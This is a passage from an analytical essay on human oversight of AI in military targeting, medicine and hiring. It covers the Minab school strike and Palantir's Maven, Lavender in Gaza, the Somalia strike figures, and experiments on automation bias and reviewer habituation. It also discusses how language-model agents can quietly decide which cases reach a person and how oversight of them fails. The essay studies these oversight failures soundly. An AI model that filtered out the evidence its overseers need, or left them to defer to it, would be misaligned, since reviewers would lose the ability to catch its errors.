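| Systemic | A clinical safety officer looks for falling accuracy across many scans | A technician checks whether scores are shifting for some groups of applicants | Supervisors and engineers study repeated errors and incidents |
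| Compliance | A compliance officer uses patient reports to require retraining | Compliance officers judge whether reported problems amount to unfairness | Audit teams compare records with aviation rules and can suspend systems |

Each layer can miss faults that another would catch. If a hiring system deducts six points from most applicants with a particular accent, a technician can see this in the averages, but a manager looking at a single score cannot. The averages can still look normal when the scan-reading tool misses one patient's bleed, which only someone looking at that scan could notice in time. A compliance officer can discover that nobody carried out a required review, but might pass a complete file on the wrong building.

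Systemic overseers need records of how the software reached its results. For air traffic control, Gaube and colleagues suggest logging intermediate steps, such as the wind estimates behind a predicted flight path, so that experts can trace why a prediction was wrong. In targeting, the log would show which reports the software merged and which it discarded. Overseers also need to find out what the right answer was. A hospital may discover a missed bleed when the patient gets worse, but an air force may never learn who was inside the warehouse unless someone investigates. Without that knowledge, the air force could count the strike as a success and leave the fault in place.

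People at different layers also have to pass information to each other. If officers reject three proposed targets in a week because of outdated database entries, they protect only those three buildings. Someone with authority over the database needs to hear about the rejections and stop the software from proposing targets based on other outdated entries.

### Approving every attack

People disagree most about how much of the real-time work should consist of approving individual attacks. Human Rights Watch wants people to control "individual attacks, not simply overall operations" (quoted in Wood 2026, *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*). The best argument for this is that conditions can change after a weapon's limits are set. If a bus stops beside the target the next day, a person who looks just before release may see it. The bus could make the expected civilian harm excessive, and the attack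 therefore unlawful.

Requiring a person to approve an attack also forces a pause. In *Losing the Loop*, Annett and Giordano (2026) argue that friction in military work used to make people stop and reflect, and that AI removes much of it. This requirement restores some of that friction and identifies a person who must answer for the attack.

But a strict version of this demand would rule out weapons that few people object to. Wood points out that many anti-missile systems, and the active protection systems that shoot down rockets aimed at vehicles, often fire without anyone approving or watching each shot. Weapons that scatter several warheads are a further problem if each impact counts as a separate attack. In law, though, an "attack" can mean a larger combined operation, so a duty to approve every attack need not extend to every explosion.

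### Setting the limits beforehand

Wood argues that people can control a weapon that nobody can watch or recall after launch, if they understand it and limit it well enough beforehand. His example is an anti-tank weapon whose radar, sound and ground vibration sensors can distinguish tanks from cars but not from heavy farm machinery. Its users could keep it away from farmland, or launch it at night, when farmers are unlikely to be out but enemy tanks may be. They could also set it to switch itself off after an hour, give it a list of markings it must never attack, and require several sensors to agree before it fires. The choice of hardware also limits what a weapon can do, since one that carries a single grenade cannot bring down a tall building.

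Michael Santoro, a management professor writing for West Point's Modern War Institute, argues that the last moment before firing is the worst time to decide how much risk to accept. Suppose soldiers warned of a threat involving a white van see one. If they fire too readily, they may kill civilians, and if they wait too long, they may miss a real attack. Nobody can eliminate both risks, so someone has to decide how much of one to accept to reduce the other. Santoro wants the military to settle this tradeoff in advance, in line with the law and its rules of engagement, instead of leaving it to one person under stress. Operators would then watch for signs that the whole system is failing, such as a drift in what it attacks, rather than second-guess individual shots.

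Critics object that combat is too unpredictable for this. Santoro replies that if a situation is too strange for a model trained on extensive data, a person under extreme pressure is unlikely to do better. This reply is less convincing when the person can wait or send someone to look. His case against overrides also assumes the operator has no more information than the system. A soldier who has just seen children climb out of the van has information the model may lack. Santoro's article gives a reason to doubt last-moment overrides, but it cites no trial of them, so it doesn't show how often they fail.

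Wood's account has a different weakness. By his definition, someone who fires blindly into the air still has meaningful control of the gun, even though they are using it negligently. If the anti-tank weapon hits a bulldozer, it was also under control, provided its user knew the risk. This definition helps establish who is responsible, but Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how much harm it prevents. Wood does require the user to be competent enough to foresee what the weapon is likely to do. He also assumes good faith and rules out weapons that keep learning in the field.

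Wood is more worried about software that only recommends. People who launch an autonomous weapon have to think through the attack first, whereas an officer using a decision support system starts from the machine's answer and may defer to it. He calls this "will-offloading", and concludes that an officer who approves every strike may have less control than one who launches a well-limited weapon and never sees its target. The contrast is less sharp in practice, because the people who set a weapon's limits may also be deferring to software, for example if a decision support system drew the map showing where the farms are.

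### When AI agents shape the options

Davidovic argues that neither approval nor limits set beforehand will be enough if AI agents gather and analyze the information. In the agents Davidovic describes, a large language model plans how to reach a goal, uses tools such as databases and sensors, checks the results and repeats until it is done. For example, a commander might ask which of several trucks is carrying a hostage. The agent could search the available video, find a patch of blue that matches the hostage's clothing in three camera views, and answer with a probability. With older software, someone would have had to program that search in advance.

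This flexibility moves choices from people to the agent. The agent decides when the evidence is sufficient and when to ask a person. It breaks an order such as "maintain air superiority over sector 7" into smaller goals and rearranges them as conditions change. It can also treat two similar situations differently because its memory contains, say, a radar pattern that preceded an ambush. An operator who sees the difference cannot easily tell whether the agent has made a mistake or used information that the operator lacks.

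Davidovic argues that, at a minimum, human judgement must help explain why the military hit one target and not another. In Davidovic's view, approval by someone who sees only what an AI agent selected does not meet this requirement. Testing by developers months earlier does not meet it either, because too much happens between their choices and the strike. People could watch the agent as it works, but it processes so much information that they would need another AI system to interpret it for them.

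This is a serious objection to approval as the main safeguard, but it may apply equally to decisions prepared by people. Commanders have always depended on staff who filter information, and a human police officer misled the prosecutor. However, agents filter far more material, and it is harder to question them about what they left out. The objection is therefore strongest when nobody has time to read the underlying evidence, and weaker when an analyst can spend a day on the reports that the agent discarded.

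It is also unclear how far armed forces have gone in using language-model agents. Davidovic knows of no public evidence that Lattice is built around one. But in its January 2026 AI strategy, the Pentagon promises agents for work "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it.

Davidovic thinks a ban on such agents is unrealistic and recommends better testing and some controls that the language model does not interpret. An agent instructed to consult a person in doubtful cases still decides which cases are doubtful. A rule in ordinary code could instead block every proposal within 500 metres of a listed hospital until a person has reviewed it, though the rule would still depend on an accurate list of hospitals.

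### Seconds to act, or days

A ship may have only ten seconds to stop an incoming missile. If the gun needs an officer's approval and the officer hesitates, the missile hits the ship. Withholding fire could kill the crew here, whereas it would have been the safe default for the warehouse. Limits set beforehand suit this case much better. The crew can activate the gun only when they expect an attack, restrict it to fast objects heading for the ship, and prevent it from firing in the direction from which friendly aircraft will return. Someone should still watch for false tracks and have the authority to switch the gun off, though they may be too late to stop the first mistaken shot.

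Davidovic's objection is weak when applied to a gun that follows fixed rules. It would matter if an agent could change the gun's definition of a threat based on past encounters, because the crew would no longer know which limits applied. Davidovic and Wood disagree about much, but both give reasons not to allow that kind of adaptation in a weapon that fires without approval.

The same limits achieve much less when planners have three days to prepare the warehouse strike. A limit on area keeps the weapon on the warehouse, which is the wrong building. Limits on the weapon guard against it straying or picking out the wrong object, but they do not correct a target that planners chose by mistake. A limit on the planning would help more, such as a rule that a database entry can lead to a strike only if someone has confirmed it in the past month.

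Approval can also work here, because there is time and a delay usually does little harm. But the approver needs more than the software's summary. One analyst could describe a new photograph of the building before seeing what the software concluded. Another could look for evidence that the building is not an ammunition store. These checks put human judgement back into gathering and analysis, where Davidovic says agents displace it. A last look before release is still worthwhile, since a crowd may have gathered in the street after the analysts finished.

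Annett and Giordano suggest adjusting autonomy to the mission, with deeper human involvement when risk is high and more autonomy when time is short. Many of the hardest cases are both risky and urgent. For example, a missile launcher parked beside a block of flats may move within minutes, and striking it may kill the residents. In such a case their advice supports both deeper human involvement and more autonomy, and the choice depends on what will happen if nobody fires. Many people could die if the launcher is about to attack a city and the commander delays, but if it is only changing position, the commander can let it go and look for it again later.

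### A procedure for choosing

An organisation can work backwards from the harm it wants to prevent:

1. Find the last moment at which someone can still stop or undo the harm, and ask what happens if nobody acts. Where inaction is safe, require a person's approval before that moment. Where inaction is dangerous, consider letting the system act by itself within limits. Some decisions are less reversible than they look. A welfare office can repay a benefit that it stopped by mistake, but it cannot undo an eviction that happened in the meantime.
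2. Compare the time available before that moment with the time a person needs to examine the case. If there is too little, move the human decision earlier, to the choice of target type, area and duration, and give someone the means to shut the system down. If no practical limits would make the risk acceptable, do not use the system for that task.
3. Find out who knows something that the system does not, and involve them at the stage where they can contribute it. If the final approver sees only the system's own output, give them an independent source of information or stop counting their approval as a safeguard.

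The point at which a person must act can vary within a single device, as with the automated insulin pumps that Gaube and colleagues describe. Clinicians choose the pump's settings beforehand, and the pump adjusts background insulin within those settings overnight, when the patient is asleep and cannot approve each change. At mealtimes the patient has to enter a carbohydrate estimate, because the glucose sensor cannot measure food they have not yet eaten. A patient who feels shaky or sweaty may also recognise low blood sugar when a faulty sensor shows a normal reading, and can suspend the pump. They need to do this before the next dose, because insulin cannot be removed once delivered. Clinicians later review the stored data and may find that the patient's glucose rises too far after most meals, which is hard to see from individual readings.

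## What human approval missed in the Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab, killing more than 150 people, most of them children. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that a preliminary Pentagon inquiry had found the United States responsible, but the government has not formally accepted blame. The case closely resembles the warehouse example. The target was a fixed building, planners had time to check it, the database entry was out of date, and US procedure required people to approve the attack.

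### How a school stayed on the target list

The school building once belonged to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Satellite images reviewed by the New York Times show that it was fenced off from the base between 2013 and 2016. Nearby watchtowers disappeared, three public entrances opened, and the walls turned blue and pink. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) reports that a play area was visible on Google Earth by 2017. Amnesty International (2026) published a satellite image from 1 December 2025, three months before the strike, that shows people standing in front of the school.

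An American intelligence analyst noticed in 2019 that the site had changed and recorded this in a digital tool. The tool was not linked to the database the military uses to develop targets, so the note never reached commanders. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* takes this account from the Los Angeles Times, which also found that analysts reviewed the building several times but nobody updated its entry. The database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual input. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule.

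Each entry in the database has an agency responsible for keeping it current. One of the Post's sources said that for the school, this was probably either the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) or the intelligence staff of Central Command, the headquarters that runs US operations in the Middle East. The DIA data that Central Command received still labeled the building a military target, and officers there used that data to create the coordinates for the strike. Accounts differ on what the military thought the building was. One person told the Post that it was listed as a factory, while the Los Angeles Times described a naval facility.

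Old imagery is only part of the explanation. According to The Decoder, the pictures were seven years old, so they dated from about 2019, roughly three years after the fence went up. Either the label was older than the pictures, or whoever examined the pictures did not compare them with earlier ones.

Several later checks could have caught the mistake. When the DIA's data is old, intelligence officers are supposed to verify the target with newer imagery from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. A separate, optional step called target vetting checks the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, though it is unclear whether it vetted them. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting on the first day of a campaign.

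Albergotti (2026) reports in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that people also normally recheck fixed targets in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they notice an anomaly, they can ask for computer-vision software to compare images pixel by pixel. But a reviewer with only the outdated file would have had little reason to ask.

According to Common Dreams, CNN reported in July that senior commanders had received messages warning that the intelligence behind some Iranian targets was years old and "needed to be re-vetted". The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the alerts were part of the Pentagon's platform for developing targets. Two of CNN's three sources said that commanders bypassed the alerts for "expediency" as they rushed to supply targets for the start of the war. Senators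 objected in a letter from Schiff's Senate office (2026) that the administration had spent weeks planning the war.

### What Maven did, and who approved the target

Maven's part in the strike is disputed. The Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir, combines satellite images, sensor data and other intelligence in one program that officers can use to plan strikes. Anthropic's Claude scans and summarises documents for it. The Post reported that during planning for the war, Maven suggested targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. Bloomberg later reported that Maven had recommended the school site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

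A former senior defence official told the Post that the building had probably been on a target list already, since the United States had planned for a war with Iran for decades. Both accounts may be true, because Maven could have taken the building from an old list and recommended it. The recommendation would then have added no new evidence, but an officer might have read it as a second opinion.

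US strike targets need human approval whether or not AI proposed them. Legal advisers review each one, and a three-star commander usually signs off. Admiral Brad Cooper, head of Central Command, said in March that humans would "always make final decisions on what to shoot". Retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision in the Minab strike too. The Pentagon has not said who approved the school as a target.

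A lawyer in this process has to judge whether a target is lawful. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* points out that a legal review based on the DIA's outdated label would not have exposed the mistake.

### The strike and the death toll

News that bombs were falling on Tehran reached the school after about 9:40 that morning, and the staff began phoning parents to ask them to collect their children. The provincial governor said the strike happened at about 10:45. Several munitions hit at least five buildings in the walled compound that held the base and the school, according to the Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026). The AP could not establish how many munitions hit the school.

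The time between explosions affects what an overseer could have done once the attack began. Just Security describes three strikes, with enough time after the first for the principal to move pupils into a prayer room and call their parents. On that account, someone might have been able to reassess the attack after the first missile. But a father who was waiting outside told the Post that two more blasts followed the first within five or ten seconds, which would have left no time to reassess.

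Counts of the dead range from 156 to 182:

- RUSI, a British defence institute, gives at least 156.
- Airwars, a London group that tracks civilian harm, identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children, and puts the total between 157 and 168.
- A UN mission also reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes.
- Iranian officials told reporters in March that at least 175 people had died.
- Iranian state media later gave 168 children and 14 adults, according to Cohen, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, a report for CNN.

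Airwars' figures are the best documented because researchers matched individual names. Iran shut down the internet on the first day of the war and kept most foreign journalists out, so outsiders could not easily check the official numbers.

### The unpublished inquiry

The Pentagon has not published its findings, and most of what is known comes from anonymous officials. Within a week of the strike, the military had completed the first two stages of its standard damage assessment, which indicated that the United States was responsible. A general from outside Central Command then led a separate investigation and submitted a report in April. Cooper told Congress on 19 May that the investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). The findings were still unpublished in late October.

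CNN's sources complained that, as of early July, nobody had ordered the third stage of the damage assessment, in which DIA analysts normally review all the relevant imagery and intelligence. They also said that Central Command had restricted access to interviews that could have helped officers still planning strikes. A US official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace the third stage. The official said the delay after April happened because the case was complex, with failures that went back years and involved several layers of the military.

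President Trump has given little reason to expect an answer. He first blamed Iran, then acknowledged in July that old intelligence or an American mistake might have been responsible. He also said he doubted there could be "a conclusive report".

The reported warnings also bear on whether anyone is legally responsible. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify a target. In March, before CNN reported that commanders had bypassed warnings, Just Security argued that using years-old data on a fixed building was hard to reconcile with that duty. But it also argued that a database error does not show the intent required for a war crime, and thought dereliction of duty was a more realistic charge under American military law. The warnings were about the age of the intelligence, so they don't show that anyone knew the building was a school, but they make it harder to argue that nobody had a reason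 to check. The UN mission went further than Just Security and found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

### Human error, AI or a bad process

Albergotti's sources, who include former military officials, blame human analysts, who they say missed changes in satellite images and public information about the school, or failed to enter it in the database. They think AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since an internet search could have revealed the school. The New York Times' sources also thought new technology was an unlikely cause. A similar mistake happened without AI in 1999, when the CIA, using outdated maps, misidentified the Chinese embassy in Belgrade as a Yugoslav arms agency and gave its location to the military. Military planners assumed the CIA had verified the site, and the bombing killed three people.

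This explains how the wrong label arose, but not why nobody corrected it before the strike. Albergotti also wrote in March, before the reports about ignored warnings. Software could have found the school, but there is no public evidence that anyone used it that way.

Others think that AI made the old mistake more dangerous. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that AI carried faulty intelligence into decisions at unprecedented speed and left fewer chances to verify it. Just Security suggests that Maven may have given the DIA's label a "false aura of analytical confidence". An officer who saw the school in a ranked list might have assumed that the software had checked it, as the planners in 1999 assumed the CIA had. The Pentagon has not disclosed what the approving officer saw on the screen, so it is unclear whether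 this happened.

Staff cuts may also have removed a check. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the military's civilian-harm teams by 90%, according to Michigan Public (2026). These teams helped commanders make sure that targets were military. Wes Bryant, who worked at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, told the Associated Press that the cuts there stopped updates to the lists of schools, hospitals and other places that the military must not attack. The lists were already known to be out of date, so it is uncertain whether a fully staffed office would have added this school in time.

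In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof (2026) argues that the debate over AI misses the main problem, which is that the Pentagon's process for choosing targets is deeply flawed with or without AI. American forces killed at least 42 people at a medical facility in Afghanistan in 2015 and ten civilians in Kabul in 2021. In both cases, she writes, operators read ambiguous information as confirmation that the target was legitimate. She also cites a study of more than 2,000 incidents, which attributed half of all civilian harm in Afghanistan to misidentification.

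Crootof's explanation fits the public evidence best, because it accounts for both the analyst's lost note and the bypassed warnings. It is also the broadest explanation, and therefore the hardest to disprove. She accepts that AI can spread bad data faster and encourage overconfidence, so Maven could have made matters worse even if she is right. To find out if it did, investigators would need to know whether Maven showed the people approving targets how old the intelligence was, and whether they checked AI-proposed targets less carefully than other targets.

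### Which conditions for oversight were missing

Sterz and colleagues set four conditions for effective oversight, and epistemic access is the one that most clearly failed. A US official told the Associated Press that the people who developed the target did not know the building was a school. But if CNN's sources are right, senior commanders knew that their information was old and needed checking again, so they could have ordered a new photograph even without knowing about the school.

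Commanders also had causal power, since they could have removed the building from the list or postponed the attack on it. The analyst who noticed the change in 2019 knew the most important fact about the building but recorded it where it could not affect the list. Nobody in the process is known to have had both the knowledge and the power to prevent the strike.

Public evidence does not settle whether the approvers had self-control, which here means being alert and composed enough to act on what they knew. Nobody has disclosed how long they spent on the school, how many other targets they reviewed that day or how tired they were.

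The commanders' intentions are also uncertain. "Expediency" suggests that they put speed ahead of checking, which would count against them. But they may have believed that a delay would lead to more deaths by giving Iranian forces time to disperse or fire back. That belief might justify attacking the base quickly, though it would be a weaker reason for including a building whose use nobody had recently confirmed.

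### What Central Command changed

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven after the strike, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which draws partly on Bloomberg's reporting. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts work out whether a building is military or civilian. The military also uses more public information about civilian activity near targets and tightened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

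These changes address how the school was missed. If Maven had compared the DIA's label with an online map, it might have flagged the conflict for an analyst. The analyst could then have ordered a new image and seen the play area.

However, Maven cannot correct the military's authoritative databases, so removing a school from one strike list leaves the wrong label in place for the next planner. The new checks also depend on public information, which may not exist for a clinic that opened last month or a house where displaced families are sheltering.

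More flags will not help if commanders ignore them, as they reportedly did before Minab. The rule suggested for the warehouse, which blocks a strike unless someone has recently confirmed the entry, would be harder to bypass than a warning. It could still allow an emergency override that requires a written reason, which someone outside the chain of command would review. Public reporting does not make clear whether the new procedures work this way, or how many outdated entries the upgraded software catches.

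### The Barisha strike and the Somalia figures

Maven's role is clearer in a 2019 strike near the Syrian village of Barisha, during the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Most surveillance was focused on his compound, but Maven's software detected a nearby vehicle that the military's human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis for Airwars, takes this detail from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*.

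A survivor named Barakat told NPR that he and two friends had been driving home from work at an olive press. The attack killed both friends and blew off his right arm. The military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review. If Barakat's account is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle, but this did not establish who was inside. The commander had to judge that during a raid, whereas analysts had years to study the school. Maps and old records, which can be used to check a building, would not have shown who was in the vehicle.

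Single strikes cannot show whether Maven generally makes attacks safer or more dangerous for civilians. Airwars and The Intercept therefore looked at Somalia, where Maven arrived at a base used by American special forces in December 2017. They compared Airwars' records of alleged US strikes in the two years before that date with those in the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the figures, from which the deaths per strike follow:

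| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Civilian deaths roughly tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the increase in strikes accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher rate per strike for the other 19. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, but that alone is weak evidence that strikes became riskier. With so few strikes, a gap that large would appear by chance roughly one time in four, even if the underlying risk had not changed.

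The rules for strikes also changed in March 2017, when President Trump designated parts of Somalia as areas of "active hostilities". Until then, strikes had required near certainty that the target was present and that civilians would not be harmed. American forces could also generally target only those members of the armed group Al Shabab who threatened the United States. The new directive let them target anyone they judged to be a member, according to The Nation's *Inside the Secretive US Air Campaign In Somalia*. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military used more private contractors.

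The stricter rules covered about 15 months of the period before Maven and none of the period after. Strikes had also begun to increase before Maven arrived. Purkiss (2018), writing for the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, counted at least 161 American strikes in Yemen and Somalia during Trump's first year in office, more than triple the previous year's total. Maven was in Somalia for only the last few weeks of Trump's first year.

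The death counts are also uncertain. In February 2020, Airwars estimated that American strikes had killed 71 to 139 civilians in Somalia since 2007, while the US military acknowledged two, according to The Intercept's *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties* (2020). The new analysis counts at least 104 deaths in four of those years, so Airwars has evidently expanded or revised its records. If local reporting improved after 2017, better records could explain some of the apparent increase.

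The Somalia figures give no sign that Maven reduced civilian harm, although Palantir told the researchers that its technology was critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". Software intended to find targets faster would be expected to lead to more strikes, and even a more accurate weapon can kill more civilians if its users fire it more often. But the figures can't show that Maven caused the increase, or rule out that deaths per strike would have risen further without it. Researchers would need to compare strikes that used Maven with strikes under the same rules that didn't, and the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI.

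## Time, workload and the tendency to agree with the machine

If an AI system makes 1,000 recommendations a day and a person needs 20 minutes to check each one, checking them all requires 333 hours of work, or about 42 people on eight-hour shifts. At 20 seconds each, one person can check them all in under six hours. Both arrangements have a human in the loop and produce approval logs that look the same.

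The number of reviewers a system needs is the number of cases times the minutes each one takes, divided by the minutes of review one person can do in a shift. Assuming eight hours of review per shift is optimistic, since people need breaks and briefings. At six hours per person, the same 1,000 cases need 56 people, and twice as many if two people have to judge each case separately.

A fast campaign doesn't always rule out careful review. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) gives the White House's count of more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days of the war. That is about 340 a day, which 15 people could review at 20 minutes per target. The actual workload was larger because planners also had to consider targets they never struck, and 20 minutes is short for a building with homes beside it. Even so, a force that can strike hundreds of targets a day could probably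 assign 50 people to review them.

But armed forces adopt targeting software partly to save staff. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin note in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) that an American army corps using Maven with 20 people matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 during the invasion of Iraq. Some of the people no longer needed to find targets could have checked targets instead.

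### The reports about Lavender

The figure of 20 seconds comes from reporting on Israel's war in Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham described Lavender, a system that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. One of his sources said that officers normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the target was male (extract in Longreads, 2024). Lavender reportedly generated at least 37,000 targets in the first six weeks of the war, according to West Point's Lieber Institute, which cites the same investigation. That is about 880 a day, and spending 20 minutes on each would have taken 37 people working eight hours a day.

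The reporting put Lavender's error rate at about 10%, according to *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026). If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. Checking the target's sex would have caught only the women among them.

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejected this account in a reply to the Guardian. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence and denied that it was a list of confirmed operatives eligible to attack. It said that analysts had to examine each target independently and that procedures required an assessment of the expected civilian harm. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) observes that the IDF did not appear to deny using digital tools to produce targets on a large scale.

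Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of reviews lasting seconds were probably wrong. They believe the way Israel used Lavender reflected how much uncertainty its commanders were willing to accept. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* cautions that outsiders cannot fully verify the claims without access to the military's systems.

Both accounts could be accurate, because the military described what its rules required and Abraham's sources described what officers did. If Kahn and colleagues are right, more time per target would have helped less, because an officer who studied a file for an hour would still have applied a standard that allowed many mistakes.

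### Why people follow wrong advice

Automation bias causes two kinds of mistake. A radiologist makes an error of commission by accepting a bleed that the software has wrongly flagged, and an error of omission by overlooking a real bleed because the software did not flag it.

People tend to agree with the machine partly because correcting it takes effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra work. Amoroso and colleagues also point to anchoring, in which people start from the answer in front of them and adjust it too little. An officer reviewing a list of proposed targets already has the list on the screen but has to look for reasons to reject a target.

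A reliable system can make the bias worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made more of these errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. The person and system together may still be safer because the system makes fewer errors, but the person catches a smaller share of them.

### Experiments with aircraft

Much of the direct evidence on military decisions comes from one experiment that researchers ran twice. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to tell friendly aircraft from hostile ones by the shape of the wings and tail. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to answer. In most rounds, they then received advice that could be wrong, were told it came from either an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

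Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from AI, the estimated chance of switching was 20% for people who knew least about AI, 25% for those with modest knowledge and 16% for those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which a little knowledge makes people overconfident.

These figures measure switching, which is the right response when the advice is good. The task was also hard, and even in practice rounds with no time limit, participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of 5, barely better than guessing. Someone who is guessing has little reason to prefer their own answer, so some of the switching was sensible and does not show bias.

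In 2025 the researchers gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. They analysed the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture. When the AI was wrong, the cadets followed it an estimated 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%. But the two groups were equally likely to reject correct advice, which happened in about 45% of the trials analysed.

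Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI helped, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The cadets were better at the task from the start, getting 77% correct during practice, compared with 52% for the public. The analysis adjusts for this, but not for every other difference between cadets and people who fill in an online survey.

### Experiments with doctors

The effect was much larger among radiologists. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 of them read 50 mammograms and assign each to a standard category of suspicion. An apparent AI system suggested a category. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish its credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

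| Radiologists | When the suggestion was right | When the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The comparison is not with radiologists working alone, so part of the gap may reflect help from correct suggestions. The system was simulated, and a real product that was wrong in 30% of cases might soon lose its users' trust. The results show that specialists can follow bad advice within their own field, but not how often they do so in a hospital.

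Experience gave more protection in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a 2025 study of nine readers. When the AI falsely marked an aneurysm, the share of scans rated as normal fell from 63% to 23% among inexperienced readers but stayed at 63% among very experienced ones. Each figure rests on only 30 readings, too few to establish that experts are immune.

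Language models present a somewhat different problem, because they give advice in fluent prose. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan in which 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the doctors, the recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases. These doctors scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for those given unaltered advice. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If the errors did not affect scores on the three sound cases, the loss on the three flawed ones was about twice as large.

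All the doctors had completed 20 hours of training that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes for six cases, more than 12 minutes each, so a fairly generous time limit did not protect them. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may have reduced the harm without removing it.

Doctors do not always adopt what an AI system writes. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real clinics, where the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help were not detectably different from those of doctors who didn't. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but it doesn't show how the doctors would have handled a serious error, because the researchers did not plant any.

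### Fading attention and rare errors

An overseer can also miss mistakes when there is no machine advice to follow. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move around a clock face for two hours and report its occasional double steps. They began missing more of them within the first half hour. Such lapses are the main danger for someone on the loop, such as the supervisor of a fleet of self-driving vehicles.

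People who have to approve each case stay busier, but their scrutiny can decline too. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents for public software projects. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% from the first tenth of their reviews to the last. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same months, so the reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient with all code.

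Better code could explain some of this, since the AI agents received updates during the study and the researchers did not measure code quality directly. Yu and colleagues think habit is the likelier cause, because the reviewers whose approvals rose most also tended to have the largest drop in comments. But reviewers have less to comment on when the code is good, so better code could produce the same pattern.

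Even alert reviewers find rare errors hard to catch. If a system is wrong once in 200 recommendations, a reviewer who spends 20 minutes on each case and handles 24 in a shift meets an error about once every eight shifts. In a 2005 experiment, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search cluttered images for a tool. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Rest breaks help with fading attention but do little about this problem, because the reviewer has learned to expect no errors.

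Many experiments include far more errors, or far more disease, than people encounter at work. For example, Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, used equal numbers of cancers and healthy cases, whereas ordinary screening finds cancer in fewer than one in a hundred examinations. People may therefore catch a smaller share of errors in routine work than in a test where they expect to find some.

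### The Vincennes and Patriot shootings

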